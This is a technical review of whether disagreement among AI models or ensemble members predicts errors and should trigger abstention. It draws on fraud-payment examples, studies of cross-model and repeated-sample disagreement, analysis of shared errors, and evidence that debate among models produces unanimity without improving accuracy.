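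When a system silently picks one reading of a treaty, it also favours some parties over others. Small island states and Indigenous communities often can't afford specialists to challenge that reading, so Nanda and colleagues consider a confident answer on a contested point unjust as well as inaccurate. The remedy here is to let people entitled to interpret the treaties decide.

Content moderation has similar conflicts over values. Two agents might review a post that mocks a religious leader and disagree about removing it because one gives more weight to free expression and the other to protecting believers from abuse. If each agent writes out its reasoning, comparing the reasons as well as the decisions helps to identify the ground:

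| Reasons | Decisions | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | The agents agree | Act |
| Different | Same | They agree on this post but may split on similar ones | Act, and review the policy |
| Similar | Different | They weigh the same considerations differently | Settle the policy |
| Different | Different | One may have missed a fact or rule that the other used | Share the facts and decide again |

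If the agents in the last row still disagree once they have the same facts, the case moves up a row and becomes a matter of policy. The comparison is only a clue, because a language model's written reasoning may not be what produced its decision.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between suspending judgement and having no opinion. A person who has never wondered whether the number of trees in a park is even has no opinion about it. They suspend judgement if they consider the question and find no basis for either answer. A chatbot's "I don't know" could reflect something like either state, and a reader can't tell from the words alone whether the system examined the evidence and found it balanced or never had any.

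Suspending judgement also differs from abstaining as the term is used for classifiers. A doctor can suspend judgement about whether an infection is bacterial and still prescribe an antibiotic, because waiting would be more dangerous. When two experts agree on every fact but value safety and service differently, there may be no factual question left to suspend judgement about.

### A diagnostic procedure

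These cases suggest looking for missing information before trying to settle weights. A gap in the evidence can look like a conflict, as with the treaties, and a ruling made too early may be about the wrong question. Amornbunchornvej's agent follows the same order, since it deals with a high residual before it considers conflicting actions. For a system that has just abstained, the steps would be:

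1. Check whether a rule forbids the action. If one does, the refusal stands, and neither new facts nor new weights are needed.
2. Go back from the summary to the members' separate outputs, reasons and inputs, and decide again with anything the summary dropped.
3. Give every member the same facts and look for gaps, such as empty fields or references that nobody followed. Share facts before conclusions, so that members don't simply copy one another.
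4. If the members still disagree, ask what finding would change each one's answer. Run the check that best separates them, if it costs less than the harm it could prevent.
5. If a fact would settle the matter but nobody can obtain it, record which fact is missing and let the default apply.
6. If no fact would settle it, pass the conflict and each side's reasons to whoever has authority over the weights. Record the ruling as a rule for later cases.

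Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole, and the fourth step relies on members reporting honestly and accurately what would change their answers.

For the held payment, the analyst would open the three scores behind the average and find the password change, then get the delivery address from the shop and give it to all three members. If they still disagreed, a phone call might establish that the customer changed the password, and the member at 0.9 might lower its estimate. But suppose the customer confirms everything and all three members rate the payment as genuine. The bank's safety expert would still block it because the recipient resembles a known investment scam, while the service expert would respect the customer's choice. Another phone call won't resolve that disagreement, and the bank has to decide how far it will go to protect customers from their own decisions.

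## Does disagreement predict errors?

When members disagree about facts rather than priorities, holding a payment makes sense mainly if the system would get such payments wrong more often than other payments.

Disagreement usually predicts errors better than chance. Among networks trained in the same way, however, it tends to predict them less well than the confidence of their averaged prediction does. Disagreement between models from different developers can also reveal errors that a single model repeats every time. Both disagreement and confidence become less reliable on unfamiliar data.

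### Two ways to score a warning

AUROC, applied to errors, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong decision has a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen right one. It depends on the whole ranking, but a review team checks only the cases with the highest scores. Error capture at a fixed review budget is the share of all errors that are among the cases the team has time to check. If a system gets 50 of 1,000 payments wrong, and the 100 payments with the highest scores include 30 of those errors, error capture at a 10% budget is 60%. Reviewing 100 payments at random would catch about 10% of the errors.

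Two scores with nearly the same AUROC can produce very different queues. Suppose one score puts 25 of the 50 errors at the very top and scatters the rest at random, while another spreads all 50 evenly over the top half. Both have an AUROC of about 75%, but at a 10% budget the first catches about 27 errors and the second only 10.

### Repeated answers from one model

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested a simple form of disagreement. They gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for a total of 520 prompt-model pairs. Each model answered each prompt five times, and its most common answer counted as its final one. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the five answers.

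In 421 pairs, all five answers matched, and 40 of those final answers were wrong (9.5%). In the other 99 pairs, 61 final answers were wrong (62%). A system that sent every pair with differing answers to a reviewer would review 19% of cases and catch 60% of the errors, about three times as many as a random selection of the same size. It would miss the 40 errors that a model repeated all five times.

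The AUROC was 80% for Claude Sonnet, 79% for GPT-4o-mini, 75% for Claude Haiku and 64% for GPT-4o. The last figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 51% to 77%, because GPT-4o made only about 14 errors.

Results also varied by task. The AUROC was 96% for instructions such as listing three colours in a set format, 68% for maths word problems and 66% for multiple-choice questions. For the instruction tasks, a program checked whether each answer obeyed the instruction, and the disagreement score used only these passes and fails. A system that can run this check can identify wrong answers without measuring disagreement, so the other two figures are a better guide to how well disagreement alone predicts errors.

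Arana and colleagues also used the score to decide when to ask a model again with an instruction to reason step by step. Asking again only after a split raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3%. Asking again every time raised it to 100% but used 952,000 tokens instead of 738,000. Perfect accuracy is surprising, since GPT-4o-mini had started at 60% on the multiple-choice questions. If the result is right, step-by-step reasoning also corrected the 40 repeated errors, so those were not fixed beliefs.

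### Where an ensemble's advantage comes from

Deep ensembles are better than single networks at deciding which cases to answer. In *Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter* (2023), Ding, Cao and Luo traced most of this advantage to cases where the members disagree. On three image datasets and three text datasets, they ranked the test cases by how much the members' predicted probabilities varied, then built two hybrid systems. The hybrid that used the ensemble on the half with the most variation and a single member on the rest performed almost exactly like the full ensemble, while the hybrid that did the reverse performed almost exactly like the single member.

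Their proof divides cases into definite ones, where all members give the same probabilities, and ambiguous ones, where they differ. It assumes that even very confident members make more errors on ambiguous cases, and that a single member is sometimes very confident on cases of both kinds. Averaging corrects some of that confidence. For an average of five members to reach 99%, every member must give at least 95%, which is unlikely when they differ. With M members, the chance that an ambiguous case gets an average confidence of t or more is at most

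M^(M−1) × B × (1 − t)^M

where B is larger if the members' probabilities cluster tightly. Suppose there are two options and the members' probabilities on ambiguous cases are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. A single member is then at least 99% confident on 2% of these cases, but an average of five is that confident on at most one in eight million. A system that answers only its most confident cases therefore accepts fewer ambiguous ones if it uses the average, and makes fewer errors. The guarantee applies only to a range of coverage, where the confidence threshold is high.

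Ding and colleagues had their ensemble abstain when the confidence of its averaged prediction was low, rather than using the spread of its members' predictions directly. Disagreement among the members already lowers that confidence, so a separate disagreement score is worth calculating only if it adds information.

### A model of the review queue

Bernardino and Aparicio examined whether disagreement predicts errors in November 2026. They kept a classifier's labels fixed and changed only the order in which reviewers would see the cases, so any difference in the errors caught came from the order. The entropy of the average prediction already includes disagreement, D, because H(p̄) = A + D.

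In their model, each case has a label y of +1 or −1, and member m returns the log-odds

a_m = yμ + u + ε_m

Here μ is the strength of the evidence for the right label, u is ambiguity that affects all members equally, such as an honest customer's unusual shopping hours, and ε_m is member m's own noise. Both u and ε_m are random with a mean of zero. The standard deviation of u is s. Cases are either ordinary or shifted, and the standard deviation of ε_m is τ₀ in ordinary cases and a larger value, τ₁, in shifted ones.

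Averaging M members divides the variance of their own noise by M but leaves their shared error, u, unchanged. In a large ensemble, nearly all errors therefore come from u, which moves every member in the same direction and causes no disagreement.

The theory covers a classifier that averages log-odds. If r is the distance of that average from zero, the chance of error is

q(r) = 1 / (1 + exp(2μr/v)), where v = s² + τ²/M

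At the same r, a shifted case is more likely to be wrong than an unshifted one because its τ is larger. Scatter among the members helps identify shifted cases, so it can add information about errors, but it adds none if the noise is the same in both kinds of case.

Their main proposition concerns ensemble size. More members make it easier to recognise a shifted case from its scatter, but they also reduce how much that knowledge says about errors. The difference in error probability between shifted and ordinary cases is at most 0.23(τ₁² − τ₀²)/(Ms²), which shrinks in proportion to 1/M. The formulas give these figures for μ = 1, s = 0.5, τ₀ = 0.3 and τ₁ = 0.9:

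| Members | Chance of error at r = 0.5, ordinary case | Chance of error at r = 0.5, shifted case | Largest possible difference at any r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 12.8% | 22 points |
| 10 | 2.1% | 4.6% | 6.6 points |
| 30 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 2.2 points |

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* points out that the number of members in an ensemble affects how stable the estimate of their spread is. With only three members, the predictions may fall close together by chance on a shifted case. But in an ensemble large enough to measure spread well, the spread adds little further information.

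### What the simulation found

The simulation covered 40 settings, with 3 to 50 members and noise in shifted cases one to six times as large as in ordinary ones. Bernardino and Aparicio repeated each setting 200 times with about 15,000 cases. The simulated classifier averaged probabilities instead of log-odds, so the proofs don't strictly apply to it.

In all 40 settings, reviewing the 10% of cases with the most disagreement caught a smaller share of the errors than reviewing the 10% whose average prediction had the highest entropy. The gap ranged from 13 to 65 percentage points and was smallest when shifted cases had the most extra noise. With six times the noise, it grew from 13 points with three members to 57 points with 50.

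Combining disagreement with confidence hardly helped either. A score that used the model's formula for the chance of error, which a real bank would not have, caught at most 3.7 points more errors than entropy. A score that learned from simulated data how to combine entropy and scatter gained little, and in some settings did worse than entropy alone.

Ranking cases by disagreement works badly because disagreement combines the uncertainty of the average prediction with the spread of the members' log-odds. When those log-odds lie close together, D is roughly p̄(1 − p̄)/2 times their variance. The factor p̄(1 − p̄) is high for cases near 50%, where errors are common. But the variance can also raise D for a case that all members classify correctly with different levels of confidence.

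The size of the loss depends partly on the probabilities the simulated members give. They typically give the right label a probability of about 73%, even though the ensemble with three members and three times the noise was right about 95% of the time. As p̄ rises from 50% to 73%, p̄(1 − p̄) falls only from 0.25 to 0.20, so scatter strongly affects the ranking. If the members were better calibrated and gave probabilities closer to 0 and 1, p̄(1 − p̄) would vary much more, and the ranking by disagreement would be closer to the ranking by entropy.

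The review budget also matters. In a variant with more ambiguity and noise, three members were wrong on 15% of cases and the loss was only 12 points. A queue that holds 10% of cases can't contain all of those errors, however the cases are ranked.

Bernardino and Aparicio's simulation shows that disagreement can be a much worse predictor of errors than confidence. They didn't test any trained detectors, so the simulation can't show how often this happens in practice.

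### Tests on trained ensembles

Doubts about disagreement in real networks go back at least to Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They point out that averaging the members' estimates reduces squared error by the variance among them. If three members estimate the probability of fraud at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and the payment is fraudulent, their average squared error is 0.357. The squared error of their average estimate is 0.25, and the difference of 0.107 is the variance. The difference is the same if the payment is legitimate.

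Disagreement measures how much averaging is expected to help on a case. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network of similar accuracy and found that their improvements on individual images were strongly correlated. This suggests that a better single model could supply most of the information in disagreement.

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) compared the scores directly in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*. They trained ensembles of five networks to classify nodules as benign or malignant, and calibrated each network. The system could suggest no biopsy, recommend a biopsy or refer the image to a radiologist. It first referred images with a high uncertainty score, using a cut-off meant to leave 80% for the next step, and then referred those with intermediate probabilities. The table compares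 three scores on 5,000 images.

| Uncertainty score | Selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage | Images sent to a radiologist | Malignant images with a suggestion of no biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon disagreement | 4.5% | 31.1% | 0.39% |
| Variance | 3.6% | 30.0% | 0.22% |
| Confidence of the averaged prediction | 3.1% | 32.3% | 0.14% |

Averaged confidence ranked errors best and disagreement ranked them worst, as in the simulation. The last column is less conclusive because it is based on only about 14 dangerous suggestions with disagreement and 5 with averaged confidence, out of 3,574 malignant images. Jensen-Shannon disagreement probably did worse than variance because it is sensitive to differences near 0 and 1. This raises the scores of images on which the ensemble is confident, and most of those predictions are right.

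The ensemble itself helped only slightly. Its average selective risk was 3.1%, compared with 3.2% for a single network, when both used confidence to decide when to abstain.

Disagreement may still help a system decide what to do with a case after abstaining on it. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of facial expressions, treats the highest class probability as a competitive score for deciding when to abstain. It argues that no single score can show whether a face is ambiguous or the image is unfamiliar, and that the two problems may need different reviewers.

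### Asking a different model

The networks in the thyroid study had the same design and training data. Language models from different companies have less in common, so one may give a different answer where another makes the same error every time.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure this with three scores based on similarity of meaning:

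- Self-inconsistency is the average difference between one model's repeated answers.
- Total uncertainty is the average difference between that model's answers and those of a panel of models.
- Cross-model disagreement is the total minus the self-inconsistency.

Suppose a bank's chatbot always gives a missing address as the reason a payment is held, and three of four other models always give a different reason. If similarity is 1 when two answers give the same reason and 0 when they don't, the chatbot's self-inconsistency is 0, while total uncertainty and cross-model disagreement are both 0.75.

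The main tests used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Both measures used ten answers, with total uncertainty taking two from each of the five models and self-inconsistency taking all ten from one. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC on every task. The gain was 15 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, and 13 points on translation from German. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, total uncertainty reached 70% for GPT-4o, compared with 59% for self-inconsistency. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 58% and 53%.

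The panel also helped detect errors that repeated sampling misses. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most self-consistent, different models disagreed more on the wrong answers than on the right ones.

The effect on a system that abstains was smaller than one would expect from the AUROC. When the system withheld the 20% of answers with the highest scores, scoring answers by total uncertainty instead of self-inconsistency raised accuracy from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA and from 69.0% to 70.2% on TriviaQA, but lowered it from 75.0% to 73.0% on TruthfulQA.

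Cross-model disagreement did less well by itself. Its selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, was higher than self-inconsistency's on seven of the ten tasks. It worked best when a question had one right answer, so that models agreed when they were right and gave varied answers when they were wrong. Good summaries of the same article can differ a lot, so on summarisation, disagreement was often unrelated to errors.

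The models on the panel also need to be plausible, different from the model under test, and weighted by credibility. Hamidieh explains in MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that choosing models from different companies was the easiest way to meet these conditions, and that more complex approaches worked less well.

### Having a second model read the answer

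*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) describes a method that needs only one answer. A second model reads the answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token itself. The score, called perplexity, is 1 divided by the typical probability per token. If the second model gives a one-token answer a probability of 80%, the perplexity is 1.25. If it gives 2%, the perplexity is 50, which suggests an error.

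They tested pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, perplexity had an average AUROC of 73%, compared with 60% for the entropy of the first model's output. On maths word problems, the figures were 62% and 58%. On TriviaQA without a supporting passage, the first model's entropy did better, at 78% compared with 75% for perplexity.

Other methods sometimes did much better but needed more computation. The next table gives the average AUROC for pairs in which the second model was more accurate by over five percentage points.

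| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with a passage | TriviaQA without | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's perplexity on the answer | 75% | 68% | 76% | 62% |
| Second model's entropy while reading it | 63% | 76% | 74% | 62% |
| Second model says whether it is right | 52% | 51% | 53% | 60% |
| Second model answers too, and the system compares | 76% | 78% | 79% | 90% |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers from the first model | 61% | 75% | 80% | 73% |

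The 90% figure for maths problems calls for some caution. In one of the pairs, the first model solved 37% of the problems and the second solved 90%. When two such models disagree, the weaker one is usually wrong, so a bank with both models would do better to use the stronger model's answer than to abstain.

A large gap in ability isn't always necessary. On MMLU, the size of the gap had almost no relation to how well perplexity detected errors, and some of the best results came from models of similar size but different families. On TriviaQA, a bigger gap helped, because the second model must have learned facts that the first has not. Qwen-7B's perplexity on Mistral-7B's TriviaQA answers had an AUROC of 42%, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy reached 85%. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to shared gaps in knowledge.

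*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project that used language models to translate code. The team tried a second model to save money, and its output disagreed with a translation the project had already accepted. That disagreement led the team to the first accepted translation it found to be wrong. The paper treats disagreement as a reason to look closer, since two different translations can both be right.

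Disagreement can also guide which models to average. Kruse, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, tested this method, MUSE, on hospital records and TruthfulQA. For predicting stays of at least three days, MUSE reached an AUROC of 61%, against 58% for the better of two single models and 54% for a plain average. For predicting deaths in hospital, it reached 60%, while one model alone reached 68%. These figures measure how well the averaged probability predicts the outcome, so they don't show whether disagreement would predict errors.

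### Why the findings seem to conflict

Bernardino and Aparicio, and Sadib and colleagues, both found that disagreement alone was worse than a score based on the whole averaged prediction. Hamidieh and colleagues found that adding cross-model disagreement to self-inconsistency was better than using self-inconsistency alone. Their sum has the same structure as the entropy of the average, with self-inconsistency in place of A and cross-model disagreement in place of D. In all three studies, then, the sum did better than the single part it was compared with.

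Disagreement can't be compared with the entropy of the average in the study by Arana and colleagues, because the members gave only labels and the two measures were therefore the same number. A bank that gets only text from a commercial model likewise has no averaged probability to use, and a vote split is much better than nothing.

The kind of member also matters. In the simulation, every member had the same u, so adding members could never reveal the errors u caused. Models from different companies have partly different weaknesses, so some of the ambiguity that members of an ensemble would share shows up as disagreement instead. The amount varies with the pair, as the example of Mistral and Qwen shows.

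It remains unclear whether disagreement between different models helps predict errors beyond what a good average of their probabilities can do. Gorbett and Jana compare disagreement mostly with scores from one model or the other, and not with the confidence of an average over both. A bank that has these probabilities should start with the averaged confidence and add a disagreement score only if doing so catches more errors on its own labelled cases.

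### Unfamiliar data

When data change, disagreement among ensemble members plausibly has an advantage over a single network's confidence. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasoning that members agree near the examples they trained on and diverge far from them. A single network may be almost certain whether an input is near its training examples or far from them.

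Abe and colleagues measured disagreement within 13 ensembles of image classifiers. Members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but each member was also less certain about them. When the researchers compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which individual members were equally uncertain, disagreement differed by at most a few percentage points. The extra disagreement was therefore not a warning separate from the members' own uncertainty.

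Ensembles may still be useful on shifted data. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tested several methods on tabular datasets whose test cases came from the extremes of the distribution. On two of three datasets, methods that combine several predictions differed more clearly from a single model when they answered only a small share of cases. A different method showed the most disagreement on each dataset, so a cut-off chosen for one kind of ensemble may not suit another.

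A fixed disagreement cut-off can let through far fewer images than intended when the images come from a new source. In the thyroid study, Sadib and colleagues applied an ensemble trained on the first dataset to 614 images from another source without changing any settings. Accuracy fell from 89% to 67%. The main rule's disagreement cut-off was meant to let half the images through, but only 21% passed. After the check for intermediate probabilities, the system sent 84% of all images to a radiologist.

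The members did disagree more, and the system became more cautious, but the decisions it still made were not reliable. It recommended a biopsy for 94 images, of which 77% were malignant, compared with a target of 95%. Without any abstention, only 55% of the images it classified as malignant would have been malignant. Even with the rule, a hospital would have had to review most images.

Confidence can stop predicting errors when inputs are distorted. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite and similar images under increasing distortion. Withholding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on normal data, but the benefit fell to zero as the distortion grew. For the most overconfident models, withholding eventually lowered accuracy, because the withheld predictions were right more often than the rest. The test used each model's own confidence, so it doesn't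 show whether disagreement between models would have worked better.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* found a similar decline on cancer images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Deep ensembles had improved the order in which the system accepted cases on familiar images of everyday objects. The paper recommends pairing abstention with a more robust ranking or a separate check for data that differ from the training data, because selective classifiers become confidently wrong as that difference grows.

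### Stronger models

It is unclear whether disagreement becomes a worse guide as models improve. In the study by Arana and colleagues, GPT-4o was the most accurate model and had the lowest AUROC, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second most accurate and had the highest. All the language models in these comparisons are now at least a year old. In the more recent VeriHarness experiments, when Claude Opus 4.8's attempts disagreed, the most common value was right less than half the time, so disagreement still signaled a likely error.

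Disagreement is weaker evidence of an error when errors are rare, even if the score ranks errors equally well. In the answer-instability study, the models split on 60% of the questions they got wrong and 9% of those they got right. With an overall error rate of 19%, that made 62% of the split answers wrong. If a stronger model had the same two rates but got only 2% of questions wrong, just 12% of its split answers would be wrong. Under Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.2, the study's models should withhold their split answers and the stronger model should give its own. A bank that upgrades its model but keeps its old cut-off could therefore hold mostly payments that the new model had judged correctly.

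## When the members agree and are wrong

A disagreement score can't detect an error that every member makes. If three fraud models all approve the same fraudulent payment, the score is zero and the payment goes through. This is false agreement, where the members accept the same false claim, here that the payment is legitimate. Consensus sampling has a similar limit, since its guarantee assumes that enough of the models don't share the fault.

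### The false-agreement rate

Suppose a bank has 1,000 confirmed frauds. One of its models approved 100 of them and another approved 50, so their error rates on frauds are p₁ = 10% and p₂ = 5%. The false-agreement rate, F, is the share of frauds that both models approved. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) derives F from the two error rates and the correlation between the errors.

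Count each error as 1 and each correct decision as 0. The product of the two numbers is 1 only when both models err, so its average is F, and the covariance of the errors is F − p₁p₂. The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

F = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if the models' errors are independent. In that case, both models approve 0.5% of the frauds, or 5 of the 1,000. If the overlap is as large as possible, the first model also makes all 50 of the second model's errors, and F is 5%.

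Disagreement exposes one of the better model's errors whenever the other model blocks the payment. The exposed share is therefore 1 − F/p₂:

| Correlation between errors | Frauds that both models approve | Better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 | 5% | 0% |

The correlation can't exceed 0.69 at these error rates, because the first model makes at least 50 errors that the second doesn't.

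A less correlated second model isn't necessarily better. Suppose the bank replaces its second model with one whose correlation with the first is 0.26 instead of 0.36, but which approves 8% of frauds. F stays at about 2.9%, because the new model's extra errors cancel the benefit of its lower correlation.

### Pairing models from different families

Banks and laboratories often choose a second model from another developer in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of true and false claims. They compared families using probes, which are simple classifiers that judge whether a claim is true from a model's internal activations. They trained two kinds:

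| Probe | Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Mass-mean | False agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Logistic | False agreement | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Correlation fell with both probes, but false agreement barely changed, and with logistic probes it rose slightly. About half of all false agreement came from the p₁p₂ term in the formula, which doesn't depend on correlation. Two of the families also contained only one model each. These two models were less accurate than average and could only appear in cross-family pairs, which raised the error rates of those pairs. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs.

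Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of the two models matters far more than whether they belong to the same family.

Gorbett and colleagues reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% by reading the models' activations with mass-mean probes instead of using their yes-or-no outputs. They compared the two methods with each accepting the same number of claims. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs. On average, the probes disagreed on only about 40% of the claims that the better probe got wrong.

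### How often models choose the same wrong answer

A multiple-choice question usually has several wrong answers, so two models can both be wrong and still disagree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

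More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, which was less than the effect of a typical difference in accuracy. Better models make fewer errors, but a second good model may miss a larger share of the errors that remain. When one model graded others against its own answers, it marked shared mistakes as correct and so overrated models weaker than itself.

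Agreement among repeated samples from one model can be even more misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 graduate students drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, since surpassed by newer ones. On difficult science questions with four options, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's answers matched in 77% of the results. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those results. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, and when it did, its majority answer was wrong 36% of the time.

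On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer to every student who asked, so the errors weren't just bad luck in sampling. A few of the questions, though, were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models in a small exploratory test. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same option on 10 of 14 questions, about twice the rate expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, too few to rule out chance.

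### What a larger panel adds

Larger panels help less than their size suggests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so in about 43 of the vote's 48 errors, at least one model was right but outvoted.

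Weak members weren't the main cause, because a majority of models with these accuracies would have been right on about 98% of the questions if their errors had been independent. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models answered more like others of similar ability than like others from the same provider, which fits the results of Kim and colleagues.

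Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between models was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

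The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best judge on 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 items. On 22 of these, they split between the two wrong labels, so a system that abstains on disagreement would have abstained. On the other 29, they all gave the same wrong label. The judges were unanimous on 319 items in total, so 9.1% of their unanimous answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

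Some of these errors are debatable, because the "right" label was the majority view of 100 people and the sample deliberately included many items that people disagreed on. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. Giving better judges more weight, or estimating each judge's typical errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

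### When every model fails

The number of effective votes depends only on correlations between pairs, and these don't determine how often all the models in a panel are wrong together. Suppose three models each misjudge 10 of 100 payments, and each pair shares two of those errors. All three models are wrong together twice if every pair shares the same two errors, but never if each pair shares a different two. Error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

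Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measures β, the share of problems that every model gets wrong. A vote or a router that returns one member's answer can't be right on more than 1 − β of the problems. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems from MATH-500, so β was 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. Its predictions were accurate for pairs of models but fell further short as the pool grew, which suggests that nearly every model fails some problems for a common reason.

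Question format had a large effect on how often every model was wrong. When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level, at least one model got each question right. With the options removed, all the models failed on 10 of 79 such questions. When dozens of models choose among four options, at least one will usually pick the right answer, if only by guessing.

A high β doesn't necessarily mean frequent false agreement, though. Models that all fail on an open-ended maths problem can give different wrong numbers, in which case a system that abstains on disagreement will decline to answer. Multiple-choice questions have few wrong options, so models that fail are more likely to agree. This may partly explain why unanimous answers from Liu's jury were far more reliable on MATH-500 than on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro.

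### Unanimous errors in a prediction market

A prediction market pays out according to whether an event happened, so somebody has to decide whether it did. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three language models decide this for 1,189 questions with known outcomes from the exchange Kalshi. The models voted separately and stated their confidence. Kota proposes that the market settle some questions automatically and send the others to a person.

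| Vote and average confidence | Questions | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, higher confidence | 563 | 97.9% | 12 |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% | 102 |
| Split | 211 | 57.8% | 89 |

Split votes were much less accurate than unanimous ones, so disagreement was a useful warning. But unanimous votes were so common that they accounted for 114 of the 203 errors. A market that escalated only the split votes would pay out wrongly in all 114 of those cases.

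Most of these errors disappear if the market also escalates unanimous votes with lower confidence. It then settles 47% of the questions itself and gets about 2% of those wrong. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Kota set the cutoff between higher and lower confidence at the median of the same questions. Many questions also concerned the same underlying market, so errors tend to come in groups.

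Shared evidence caused some of the unanimous errors. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. All three models received the same ten articles about that season's hosts, none of which mentioned Powell, and all three wrongly answered no. A fourth model with the same articles would probably have agreed with them.

### How debate removes disagreement

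Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and answer again. Accuracy was 76%, compared with 83% for the separate votes. Kota blames confident but wrong arguments, but the paper's own counts show that most of the drop must have another cause. Models changed a right answer to a wrong one 45 times and a wrong answer to a right one 43 times, a net loss of two answers, while the drop in accuracy amounts to about 80 questions. Even before any discussion, unanimous answers were right only 80% of the time in this run, compared with 88% in the other.

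In a more carefully controlled experiment, debate removed nearly all disagreement but hardly changed accuracy. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven providers judge whether computer programs were correct, first separately and then in three rounds of debate. Among the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. The panel made 24 errors before the debate, 8 of them unanimous, and 22 after the third round, all of them unanimous.

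The judges needed very little persuading. Shu repeated the second round under different conditions, using 280 programs:

| What the judges saw before answering again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (First, separate verdicts) | 43% |
| Random verdicts presented as those of other judges | 78% |
| Nothing, only a request to look again | 84% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 90% |
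| The other judges' real verdicts, with reasons | 94% |

A second look without any contact between the judges produced about 80% of the increase. Seeing the reasons as well as the verdicts added only about 4 points. In the real debate, 96% of the changes in judges' verdicts were towards the majority they had seen.

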